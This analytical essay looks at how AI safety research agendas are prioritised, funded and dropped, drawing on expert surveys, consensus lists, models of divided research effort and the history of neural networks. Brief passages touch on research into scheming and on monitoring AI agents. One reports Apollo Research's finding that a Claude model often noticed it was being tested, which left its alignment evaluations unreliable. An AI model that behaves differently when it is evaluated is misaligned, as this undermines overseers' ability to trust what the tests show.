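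In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a physics doctoral student asked whether MATS would draw them into streetlight research. One person replied that it would use up their motivation and pressure them to do conventional work, and that they might do better with $30,000 a year and time to think. Others recommended MATS because participants learn about many agendas, argue with people who disagree, and can change direction afterwards. Nobody in the discussion had data on what former participants work on several years later, which would help to settle the question.

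### After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team

A company can stop supporting research for reasons other than a failed experiment, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's departing leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to products.

One of the team's best-known projects was about weak-to-strong generalisation. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and their feedback will contain mistakes. To study this with existing models, the researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 could have copied GPT-2's errors, but on many language tasks it did considerably better than GPT-2, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers.

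The team had published this work, so other people could continue it. Anthropic, Leike's new employer, later included weak-to-strong generalisation among its recommended research directions and asked for better ways to measure and improve it. Outsiders could not have continued MIRI's secret project. The field still lost a large group at a leading company with a promise of computing power, and a published paper cannot replace that. A funder could have learned a lot about OpenAI from the closure alone, but very little about the method.

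### Asking 53 experts

A field can also openly ask its experts which agendas deserve more money. O'Brien and colleagues, three of whom worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveyed researchers, who rated 105 areas of technical work. Several earlier reviews had described the field, but the team knew of none that had ranked so many technical areas.

Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise and scored the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. The importance score measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability score measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the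 two averages to get a "promise" score of up to 25.

The team invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors on important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about half of them academics. Some results appear below, with the number of raters in brackets. The promise scores for the last two areas are the products of their averages.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
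|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
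| Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.88 |

Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. Every area in the category on how several AI systems interact ranked in the top 30. Traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. It includes the study of why very large networks do not simply memorise their training data, and of which solutions a training method tends to find.

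The ELK result closely matches Wentworth's story. Experts who knew the subject considered it important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. A funder who ranked areas by promise would choose Bob's kind of project over Alice's, and people who think Alice's problem matters would approve. O'Brien and colleagues noticed this effect and published a separate list of important areas with low tractability scores, for funders who can wait. Most of the largest gaps on that list were in computer security, so ranking by promise penalises more than theory.

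The exact order means very little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it 5. If one had given it 3, its average would have fallen to 4.33 and its promise score to about 18.4, which would have put it in sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues also left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, including every area under fairness, privacy and ethics. Those areas are missing because too few specialists answered, so their absence is not evidence that anyone thought the work unimportant.

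Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects, which the team could not check because the survey was anonymous. Machine-learning theory still scored low, although its ratings presumably came from people who had chosen that category as their own. The definition of importance may have lowered these scores, because a theorist could consider a question fundamental and still not believe that answering it would prevent 100 deaths.

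The averages also hide disagreement, especially about interpretability. Experts largely agreed that validating and applying interpretability methods was worthwhile, and this area reached the top 15. But the importance ratings for analysing features and circuits had a variance of 2.95, so a typical rating was about 1.7 points from the average on a five-point scale. Some respondents evidently thought this work essential, while others thought it nearly worthless. The survey closed weeks before Google DeepMind's team announced that it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders.

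Respondents judged what $10 million could do for one area, but Open Philanthropy's call for proposals averaged about $2 million per area. Some areas that look tractable at $10 million may need a laboratory or a large team before they produce anything, and $2 million might not pay for either.

### Lists that everyone can sign

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from a conference that April of more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from existing reviews and priority lists, among them lists by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants then commented over several rounds until the document reflected points of broad agreement. It divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

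The organisers repeated the exercise in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) moved societal resilience out of the section on control and made it a fourth main area. The organisers argued that growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also called for more work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and on models that recognise tests or undermine oversight. Another priority was to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems, so part of the Superalignment team's subject remains a research priority.

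These changes show that such a list can respond to events. But neither edition ranks its topics or gives grounds for ending work on any of them. The science of measurement had its own heading in 2025 but not in 2026, and the headings don't show whether it became less important or was moved elsewhere. People who want a document that more than 100 participants can support have good reason to add topics and little reason to remove them, since at least one participant would probably defend each topic.

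Anthropic made its list more simply. Members of its Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important, and the company sorted these into categories such as AI control, scalable oversight and understanding how models reason. Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive. It also warns that it is not offering to support work in these directions and lacks the capacity to pursue many of them itself.

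The list covers work that researchers can do now and that AI developers will find useful later. Agent foundations is not one of its categories, which is unsurprising, because most of that work has no obvious user at an AI company yet. Someone choosing a first project could sensibly start from the list, but an omission does not imply that Anthropic thinks the work has no value.

### How much the agreement is worth

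The three exercises agree on much, including the need for better evaluations and closer monitoring of AI agents, but they had sources in common, so their agreement is not fully independent. O'Brien and colleagues based their list of areas mainly on a 2024 review led by Usman Anwar. The Singapore drafters also used that review, along with Anthropic's priorities. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee sat on the 14-member steering committee in 2026.

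Raters who have studied the same papers and worked for the same few employers will tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect. If the errors of n raters have an average correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight raters and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 8 / 3.1, or the equivalent of about 2.6 independent raters. Eighty such raters would be equivalent to about 3.2. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI safety experts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. A funder who wants a better ranking might learn more from a few qualified people outside the usual circles than from dozens more respondents within them.

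It would also help to know whether highly rated areas go on to produce more results. O'Brien and colleagues presented their survey as the first of its kind, so they had no earlier technical ranking to check. A later check would be hard to interpret, because funders may give more money to the areas that experts recommend. Those areas would then produce more results even if the experts had chosen badly.

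Developments in evaluations since the survey allow a first, rough comparison between expert ratings and later progress. Experts rated evaluation methodology 4.2 out of 5 for tractability, with unusually little disagreement. Participants in the 2026 Singapore meeting still described AI auditing as immature. They reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found that Claude 4.6 frequently commented on being tested. Apollo Research concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of how aligned the model was. This doesn't refute the ratings, which concerned what an additional $10 million would achieve, but it shows that expert agreement doesn't guarantee quick progress on a problem.

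Rankings are most useful for finding gaps. If specialists consider an area important and tractable but hardly anyone funds it, a foundation has a good reason to look more closely. A low score is a much weaker reason to retire an agenda, particularly when it comes from three or four people or reflects a two-year limit.

### What happened when leading scientists died

All these methods give considerable influence to established researchers, who review grants, supervise newcomers and answer surveys. It is hard to measure how much their influence keeps a field from changing, because leading scientists usually step back gradually, and often when their field is already changing. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin partly avoided this problem in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) by studying leading scientists who died early.

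"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists in the United States who died while still active in research, from a sample of 12,935. It uses a program that finds related medical articles to identify the small subfields in which each scientist had worked, and matches these with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. It then compares how the number of publications changed in the two groups after each death, because publication rates also rise and fall for many other reasons.

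After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with them published about 8% more than a comparison group would predict. Many of these scientists came from outside the subfield and were not established rivals within it. They drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited.

When they died, few of the scientists were in a position to block newcomers directly, for example by editing journals or sitting on funding committees. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own subfield. They were also less likely to enter a subfield if the leader's surviving collaborators controlled funding or journals, or if its researchers were closely connected.

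This is stronger evidence than Wentworth's imagined newcomers, because it compares what researchers actually did. It supports the idea that prominent people can keep others out of a subject without refuting their ideas or even intending to exclude them. But 8% is a modest change, and citations measure attention more directly than truth. The finding also doesn't mean the leaders were wrong, since newcomers could have been extending sound work with new tools.

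The comparison with AI safety is also limited because the life scientists in the study worked in a large, well-funded system where many qualified people were ready to enter a neighbouring subject. Some AI safety agendas have only a handful of researchers, and if their leader leaves, there may be no outsiders ready to come in. When MIRI gave up on alignment research, some people took its exit as a reason to stay away. A leader's departure is most likely to bring new people into a subject when they can still get paid to work on it, and in AI safety that pay depends on a few companies and foundations.

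## How many agendas should run at once: models of divided research effort

Companies and foundations decide on teams and grants one at a time, and nobody decides how many AI safety agendas should run at once. Philosophers of science have used simple mathematical models to study this kind of question. The models leave out most of what happens in real research, but they show which facts the answer depends on.

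### Kitcher's chemists

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays, and they never find the answer because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but a ruler who could assign chemists to methods would have put some on model-building.

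Laudan distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, so a chemist can believe in one method and work on another. Kitcher thinks this distinction alone doesn't justify working on the less likely method, because a scientist who cares only about reaching the truth herself should work on whatever is most likely to get her there. Working on the less likely option becomes reasonable only when she belongs to a group and others are already working on the likelier one.

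His model gives each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, n:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. The first few people add the most, and each later one adds less. With two methods and N people, Kitcher finds that the community should divide whenever

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

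In Kitcher's model, a research community should divide its effort between two methods if it has many people, if added effort quickly raises a method's chance of success, or if the two methods are about equally promising. A large field can therefore have good reason to support a method that everyone considers inferior. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, which matters a lot for AI safety.

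### A worked example

Suppose that agenda A is viable with probability 0.5 and agenda B with probability 0.2, independently of each other. An agenda that isn't viable always fails, and a viable one with n people working on it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−n/20). Suppose also that one success is enough. These numbers are invented, since nobody has reliable ones for real agendas.

With 100 people, all of them on A, the chance of success is

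0.5 × (1 − e^(−5)) = 0.497

If 70 people work on A and 30 on B, the chances for the two agendas are

A: 0.5 × (1 − e^(−3.5)) = 0.485

B: 0.2 × (1 − e^(−1.5)) = 0.155

The field fails only if both agendas fail, so its chance of success is

1 − (1 − 0.485) × (1 − 0.155) = 0.565

Moving 30 people away from A lowers A's chance of success by only about 0.012, because A already had nearly all the people it could use. The same 30 people give B a 0.155 chance of success.

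A field of ten people, by contrast, should keep everyone on A, because the last three people still add a lot to A's chance of success. With all ten on A, that chance is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.197. With seven on A and three on B, A's chance falls to 0.148 and B's is only 0.028, so the field's chance of success is 1 − 0.852 × 0.972 = 0.171.

The example also shows where the change comes. If a people work on A and b on B, the chance that both agendas fail is

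0.4 + 0.4e^(−a/20) + 0.1e^(−b/20) + 0.1e^(−(a+b)/20)

For a field of a given size, only the two middle terms depend on how people are divided. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when a − b = 20 × ln 4, or about 28. So A should have about 28 more people than B, and a field with fewer than 28 people should put nobody on B. For 100 people the best division is 64 and 36, which gives 0.566. Dividing them 70 and 30 is hardly worse, so a funder would lose little by getting the division only roughly right.

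### Agendas that fail together

The calculation assumed that A and B were independent. Correlated agendas depend on the same assumption and so tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, B is viable only when A is. Then there is a 0.3 chance that only A is viable, a 0.2 chance that both are, and a 0.5 chance that neither is. With 70 people on A and 30 on B, the field's chance of success is

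0.3 × 0.970 + 0.2 × 0.993 = 0.490

That is slightly worse than the 0.497 from putting everyone on A. When both agendas are viable, the 100 people have the same combined chance of success either way. When only A is viable, the 30 people on the other agenda are wasting their time.

If A and B can never both be viable, as in Kitcher's model, the same division does much better, because the two chances add up to 0.485 + 0.155 = 0.640. The gain from dividing the field thus ranges from slightly below zero to 0.143, even though each agenda's chance of being viable does not change.

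However, dividing researchers stops being worthwhile only when the overlap is almost complete. In this example, a 70–30 split still beats putting all 100 people on A as long as B has at least about a 2% chance of being viable in a world where A is not. The last 30 people add so little to A that they are more useful on B, even at such low odds. In a field of ten people, moving researchers to B at those odds would lose much more than it gained.

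A list of 70 agendas may therefore contain far fewer than 70 separate bets. For example, a funder who already supports debate would get little protection against its failure by adding iterated amplification, because the two share a weak point in the interaction between AI systems. Methods that examine a model's internals would add more protection because they don't need the systems to remain honest rivals, although a sudden enough jump in capability might defeat all three approaches. When comparing two agendas, a funder should ask how likely the second is to work if the first turns out to be impossible, which can be very different from its overall chance of working.

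Related agendas also have an advantage, because a failure in one is evidence about the others. A field can therefore test a shared assumption in the agenda that needs the fewest resources before committing more to the rest. An unrelated agenda protects better against the others failing, but their failures provide no evidence about whether it will work.

### How small a team can be

Under the formula used above, the first person on an agenda is the most productive. Suppose a field can choose among many independent agendas, each viable with probability 0.2, and divides 100 people equally among those it chooses. If the first person were always the most productive, more agendas would always be better, and the field would do best with the strange arrangement of 100 agendas of one person each.

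Kitcher doubted that returns always behave like this. Perhaps a method makes slow progress until it has a critical mass of workers, then speeds up, and finally slows again when it has nearly all the people it can use. He described this with an S-shaped curve. If a method needs m people to reach its full chance p, then with a smaller number n its chance is

p × (3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

If m is 20, for example, a team of ten has half the full chance, a team of five has about 16% of it, and one person has less than 1%. The table shows the field's chance of at least one success under both curves.

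| Number of agendas | People on each | Chance if the first person adds most | Chance with a critical mass (m = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.513 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.559 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.135 |

If each agenda needs a critical mass of researchers, the best number of agendas is about six. Beyond that, each new agenda takes people from teams that need them. This is the argument against fragmentation, where a field spreads over so many agendas that few reach a useful size. But having only one agenda does badly in both columns.

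A minimum team size can also change the decision when there are only two agendas. With no minimum, a field of 40 people choosing between A and B from the worked example should put about six people on B. This gives a 0.439 chance of success, compared with 0.432 if everyone works on A. But if a team of fewer than 15 can achieve nothing, those six people would contribute nothing. Putting 15 people on B would reduce the chance of success to 0.425, so all 40 should work on A.

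Real agendas need very different amounts of staff and computing power. One mathematician can make progress on agent foundations, but someone who trains interpretability tools on large models needs engineers and a lot of computing power. A funder who applied the same minimum size to both would close small agendas that were already big enough for their work. It is more useful to ask what a team could do with one more person, and whether it would lose most of its output if one person left.

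### Credit for being first

Nobody can assign researchers in the way these calculations require. Kitcher suggested that ambition might produce some of the same division of effort. Suppose that whoever finds the structure of the molecule will win a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Each scientist's chance of winning is then the chance that their method succeeds divided by the number of people using it, and they switch if the other method offers better odds.

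In the worked example, if all 100 people work on A, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize (0.497/100). Someone who moves to B alone has almost a 1% chance, although B is much less likely to succeed. Others will follow until the odds are about equal. Under Kitcher's assumption that only one of the two can be right, people would settle with 79 on A and 21 on B. The field's chance of success would then be 0.620, compared with 0.648 under the best possible division, 59 and 41. Selfish researchers would therefore secure most of the benefit of dividing the work without any central plan.

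Michael Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used similar reasoning to explain the priority rule, by which scientists give almost all the credit for a discovery to the person who makes it first. He treats any reward system as a way of distributing researchers among programmes. He argues that the priority rule works especially well when a second success adds little to what society gained from the first, as when someone finds the structure of a molecule that is already known.

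AI safety only partly meets that condition. If two methods for supervising AI systems fail in different circumstances, a company can be safer using both than using either one alone. The second success is then also valuable, and a rule that rewards only the first would lead too few people to pursue it. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) makes the related argument that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings will hold up when repeated, and that the rule discourages people from checking. This matters in AI safety, where the standard tests for sparse autoencoders turned out to be unreliable.

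The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed structure, but nobody can yet check whether a method will keep a very capable AI system safe. Researchers therefore compete for the credit available now, which comes from papers, benchmark results and the approval of established researchers. Kitcher's result depends on credit going to the work the community wants. When it doesn't, ambition may lead researchers to choose easier problems over more important ones, as in Wentworth's streetlight analogy.

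A different problem arises when an agenda needs a critical mass of researchers. If B needs 20 people to reach its full chance of success, one person who leaves A for B has only a 0.15% chance of the prize and is better off staying. Everyone therefore stays on A, even though 20 people who moved together would each have a 1% chance. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A foundation could do the same by funding one team of 20 instead of offering small grants to individuals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved as a group when it turned away from sparse autoencoders, so its new agenda was staffed from the start.

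Critics have asked how scientists could know the probabilities the model depends on. Kitcher replied that the numbers represent rough judgements, such as a sense that too many people are using a method. That is a fair defence of the model for chemistry, but respected people in AI safety disagree so much about which agendas could work that many would not agree on which one was overcrowded.

### When everyone sees the same bad luck

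Kitcher's scientists know each approach's odds of success and need to divide themselves well among the approaches. In other models, scientists start out uncertain and learn from one another's results, which raises the question of how much they should share. In Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), four medical researchers choose between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. Their estimates of the chance that the new one is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one.

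Suppose that the new treatment is in fact better but both tests go slightly against it. Each of these results had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse. When the researchers share their results, the most hopeful one first updates on her own:

0.66 × 0.4 / (0.66 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6) ≈ 0.56

She would still prefer the new treatment. After she adds her colleague's result in the same way, her estimate falls to 0.46. The other three are also below 0.5, so nobody tests the new treatment again. They learn nothing about the new treatment by studying the old one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two unlucky results was 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the most hopeful researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, she would have run another test and might have corrected the error.

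Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only the results of her two neighbours. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. A "wheel" is a cycle with one researcher in contact with all the others. Over 10,000 runs for each size of group, the cycle found the better option most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster.

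An unlucky result reaches fewer people in a sparse network. Zollman also considered groups of six in which only one person was still testing the better option. The chance that nobody would be testing it in the next round was almost three times as high in a complete network as in the most reliable sparse one.

The benefit comes from what philosophers call transient diversity, in which a group investigates several options long enough to learn which is best and then settles on one. Limited communication can produce it. In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that starting with people whose opinions are hard to change can also produce it. The diversity has to end at some point. If researchers are both isolated and stubborn, they may still disagree long after the evidence is sufficient, and the people on the worse option could have been doing something useful.

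### How often the effect occurs

Zollman's simulations don't establish that AI safety researchers should share less, because the two options they compared are extremely difficult to tell apart. The old one succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran the model with a much wider range of numbers. With ten researchers who each made 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% and above.

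The effect also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network settled on the better option in 99.12% of runs, and the cycle did so in every run. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network only 20, and few people would wait almost a hundred times as long to remove an error rate of less than 1%.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that less communication helps only when learning is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, each collects little data at a time, and the options are similar. When learning was easier, sharing less only slowed groups down. They never found that it made groups less accurate in this model.

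Parts of AI safety plausibly meet all three conditions. Some agendas have only a handful of researchers, decisive experiments are rare, and experts cannot agree which methods work better. But as Rosenstock and colleagues point out, nobody knows which model, if any, describes a given research community, and in other models sharing works better. In one that they also re-examined, researchers sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. If they do this often enough and the options are hard to tell apart, a complete network does better than a cycle. In another, some participants always push one view whatever the evidence, and well-connected groups again do better. AI companies have a commercial interest in some answers about safety, so this last result is a good reason for openness.

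Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies for groups in difficult conditions. Some researchers can keep working on the option that looks worse, or the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either approach prevents early bad luck from deciding the outcome, while everyone still sees all the results. Secrecy also has costs that aren't in the model, as MIRI's secret project showed.

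When Google DeepMind's team pulled back from sparse autoencoders, it published its negative results and other groups carried on, which is roughly how these remedies would work in practice. The danger in Zollman's model would have arisen if every group had stopped after the same few tests.

In Zollman's example, an abandoned option is lost forever only because nobody can learn about it without using it. He notes that researchers who received evidence from elsewhere could recover. Real fields often receive such evidence, as happened with Prout's hypothesis. A written revival condition is useful in these cases because it specifies which outside result should lead people to reconsider the abandoned option.

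### Followers and mavericks

In all these models, researchers choose among options that are already known. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, wanted to describe research in which people find new approaches as they go and one discovery doesn't end the search. They represent a topic as a landscape in which each position is an approach, a combination of a question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The height at each position represents the importance of what researchers would learn by using that approach.

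The simulated scientists start on low ground and cannot see the hills. In the simplest version, they ignore one another. Each one takes a step and continues if the ground has risen. If it has fallen, the scientist steps back and turns in a random direction. Weisberg and Muldoon compared these independent scientists with "followers", who prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks", who avoid them. Groups of followers did worse than independent scientists, and groups of mavericks did far better than both. In mixed groups, the mavericks also helped the followers achieve more, so Weisberg and Muldoon considered a mixture ideal for many kinds of research.

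The result supports eccentric agendas less strongly than it may seem to. The landscape has only two dimensions of approach, and Weisberg and Muldoon acknowledge that realistic landscapes would have many more, often with small peaks where a searcher could get stuck. Their model also requires scientists on the same topic to agree, at least roughly, on how important a result is. In AI safety, someone who expects a sharp left turn and someone who expects steady progress would disagree about which approaches lead to important results.

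Mavericks also need to know what others have tried, but AI safety has kept poor records of abandoned work, so a newcomer who wants to avoid old approaches may repeat one without realising it. If every researcher avoided what others had done, nobody would check anyone's results. The model is better evidence for keeping good records of past work than for any particular proportion of mavericks.

### Working to a deadline

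Exploration is useful only if there is time to use what it finds. A field can spend five years exploring a second agenda and learn that it is the better one, but this doesn't help if the systems that agenda was meant to make safe arrive after three years.

The worked example can include time by counting work in person-years. Suppose the original figures described ten years of work, so that 100 people contribute 1,000 person-years in total. With a shorter deadline, they contribute fewer. The table compares the two ways of dividing 100 people between independent agendas A and B.

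| Years available | All 100 on A | 70 on A and 30 on B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.459 | 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.565 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.595 |

With two years left, the field does best if everyone works on A. If there are twenty years left, the last 30 people would add almost nothing to A but a great deal to B. For a field of this size, assigning anyone to B is worthwhile only if more than about 2.8 years remain.

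AI company leaders' forecasts for the full automation of AI research fall on both sides of that line. They range from mid-2027, less than a year away as of late 2026, to 2035, about nine years away. Under the model's invented figures, a funder who believed the earliest forecast should put everyone on the most promising agenda, while one who believed the latest should divide the field. Someone who expected decades of slow progress would have even more reason to divide it.

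A deadline also changes the case for sharing results. In the simulation with 100 researchers, a field with time for 100 rounds would normally have finished if everyone saw all the results, but would still have had most of its work ahead if the researchers were arranged in a cycle. Zollman held that the choice between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances, and a short deadline clearly favours speed.

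Some people draw the opposite conclusion from short timelines, arguing that if there will be no second attempt, the field must make several uncorrelated bets now because it cannot wait for one agenda to fail before starting another. The worked example partly supports them. A field with twenty years could put everyone on A for ten years and, if A had not succeeded, everyone on B for the next ten. Its chance of success would be 0.597, the same as if it had divided its people equally from the start. A field with only two years doesn't have time to try agendas in sequence, so it has to start immediately on any it wants to try.

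Whether the argument holds then depends on the size of the field. Five hundred people do as much work in two years as 100 people do in ten, so they too would raise their chance from 0.497 to 0.565 by assigning 30% of their people to B. For 100 people with two years, the same division lowers the chance from 0.316 to 0.290. Short timelines justify uncorrelated bets only if the leading agenda already has about as many people as it can use. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, so it may well have reached that point. If it has, a few dozen people would do more good on an agenda that does not share its assumptions. It would probably be a mistake to broaden the field by taking people from a small agenda that is making good progress and lacks staff.

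Adding researchers can make up for having fewer years only if they can work in parallel. Separate teams can often do this when experimenting on current models, because each can test a different method. Parallel work is much harder in mathematics, where proving one result may require another first, so the case for a long theoretical agenda depends on the chance that there will be more time.

A funder who is unsure about the deadline should plan for more than the most likely date. Suppose the deadline is either two years away or twenty. With 100 people, dividing the field loses 0.026 if the deadline is short and gains 0.095 if it is long. The funder would have to be about 79% sure of the short deadline before putting everyone on A made sense. A funder who thinks the short deadline is 60% likely, for example, should still keep some people on the second agenda.

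## What history shows about dropping alternatives too early or too late

Models of how to divide effort among research agendas require probabilities that nobody has for AI safety, so people who argue about dropping agendas often turn to history. Their favourite example is the neural network, which most American AI researchers and funders gave up on in the 1960s and which now underlies the systems that safety researchers study. Nineteenth-century chemistry seems to support a similar lesson, because chemists kept several rival systems going and later combined them. Physicists rejected a claim of cold fusion in 1989, and the rejection held up after a well-funded group returned to the claim in 2015.

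### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes his Mark 1 machine, which had 400 light sensors and 512 intermediate units. Each intermediate unit could receive signals from up to 40 sensors, and the intermediate units fed eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a weight, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. Training changed only these weights.

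Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of MIT, favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to rules. In the mid-1960s they set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969.

The simplest example of the difficulty is "exclusive or", where a unit should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, four conditions must hold:

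0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works. Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and subtracts enough from the total to keep the output unit off.

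Minsky and Papert proved similar results for whole images. To tell whether the number of active points is odd or even, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit that receives signals from every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs units that receive signals from more and more points as the image grows. On a 100-by-100 grid, each would have to receive signals from many hundreds of points.

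They also considered units that each see only a small area. Some figures are in two pieces that a small change at either the left or the right end would join. Making both changes, however, leaves the figure in two pieces. The units on the left respond the same way whatever happens on the right, so the effects of the two changes add up. If each change alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. An ordinary computer program handles both tasks easily.

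All these proofs concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. Neural network researchers already knew that more layers would remove such limits, but they had no good way to train the extra layers. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about multilayer machines. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called finding out whether they were right an important research problem.

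Many people took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, whose researchers had their own funding and authority to justify. Papert (1988), who acknowledged that he was not a neutral observer, complained that AI researchers had used the book as proof that neural nets were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. Olazaran goes further and denies that the critics' case was intrinsically superior. This is a fair judgment of their guess about networks with several layers, but it is too strong for their theorems, which are correct.

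The main groups working on neural networks had left the field before *Perceptrons* appeared, so the book can't explain why most researchers left. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford could not train networks with several layers and had moved to signal processing, where its methods worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its neural network machine in 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by symbolic AI. By Olazaran's account, the book was the last of several factors that drove researchers away.

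### Who kept working, and on what money

Rosenblatt carried on at Cornell, building a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. His main supporter was the US Office of Naval Research, which typically had $40,000 or $50,000 for a project. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. That choice mattered because most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Department of Defense, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). A rule in the 1970 defence budget then required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. A colleague recalled that Rosenblatt had very little money left in the months before he died in a boating accident in 1971.

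During the 1970s a few researchers kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, James Anderson and Stephen Grossberg in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work was closer to psychology or neuroscience than to AI, which made it easier to fund. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* reports that the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research supported projects by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Hinton to model human cognition in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Sloan Foundation paid to bring together a group of junior scientists that included Hinton, according to the Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES* page.

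In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train networks with several layers, a problem Widrow's group had given up on. The next year, Rumelhart, McClelland and their group published two volumes that reintroduced neural networks to AI researchers as an alternative to symbolic AI. So neural network research recovered through people outside AI whose funders wanted to understand the mind.

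### How much time the field lost

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes much of the delay to hardware. She uses "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, dates from 1963 by her account, and researchers reinvented it twice. But training requires huge numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they moved data through one narrow channel. Researchers made rapid progress only after they borrowed graphics processors from video games in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

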